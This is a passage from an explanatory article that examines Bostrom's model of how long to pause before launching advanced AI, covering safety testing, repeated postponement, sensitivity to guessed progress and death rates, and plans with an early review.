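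Bostrom also models what developers could learn from safety tests during the pause. They don't know the starting risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the risk at that moment. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing. In the scenario described above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In a different scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can launch sooner when the system is probably safe. Testing would help much less during a delay for philosophy unless researchers could find tests that bad philosophy fails.

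### Repeated postponement and guessed rates

One commenter on Bostrom's paper worried that people who followed the model would never launch the AI. If they ran it today, the best delay might be three years, and if they ran it again next year, it might be another three, because the people then alive would still have an average of 40 years left.

The simplest version of the model doesn't have this problem. The risk at which people should launch depends only on the death rates and on r, so it stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls. With an r of 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the remaining wait is 9.5 years if people calculate it today and 8.5 years if they calculate it again a year from now.

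The worry is justified if the estimated risk fails to fall. Suppose philosophers solve one problem each year and discover another that is just as serious. They would still estimate the risk at 50 per cent, and if they still expected rapid progress, they would recommend another 9.5 years every time. This could realistically happen in philosophy, because learning more about a question often reveals new difficulties. People could avoid these repeated extensions by estimating r from the progress made earlier in the delay instead of the progress they hoped to make next.

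That would also help with a more basic weakness, which is that all these results depend on guessed rates. Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers, and says the models mainly illustrate how different assumptions affect the answer. But the guesses can determine whether any delay is justified. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait for living people is 9.5 years if r is 0.1 and zero if it is 0.01, and nobody has measured r for either safety research or philosophy.

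The model's assumed death rate is also too high for the early years of a delay. At the actual rate of about 0.76 per cent a year, an r of 0.01 no longer favours an immediate launch. Waiting is better until the risk has fallen to about 39 per cent, a threshold that would rise as people aged and their death rate increased. The best wait would probably be around ten years. The claim that slow progress favours launching at once is therefore partly a result of the model's simplified death rate.

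If nobody knows how fast progress will be, a delay with an early review can be better than either a long commitment or an immediate launch. Imagine that r is equally likely to be 0.1 or zero, that the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent, and that two years of work would reveal which rate is correct. Using Bostrom's original death rates, the three plans give living people these average life expectancies:

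| Plan | If r is 0.1 | If r is zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 years | 700 years | 700 years |
| Wait 9.5 years whatever happens | 899 years | 561 years | 730 years |
| Wait two years, then continue only if the risk is falling | 899 years | 668 years | 783 years |

A review works best if progress shows early. With ten problems to solve, the chance of solving them all would rise only from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent in the first two years of Dai's example, so reviewers might wrongly conclude that the delay was failing. They would do better to count how many problems philosophers had solved, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a solution.
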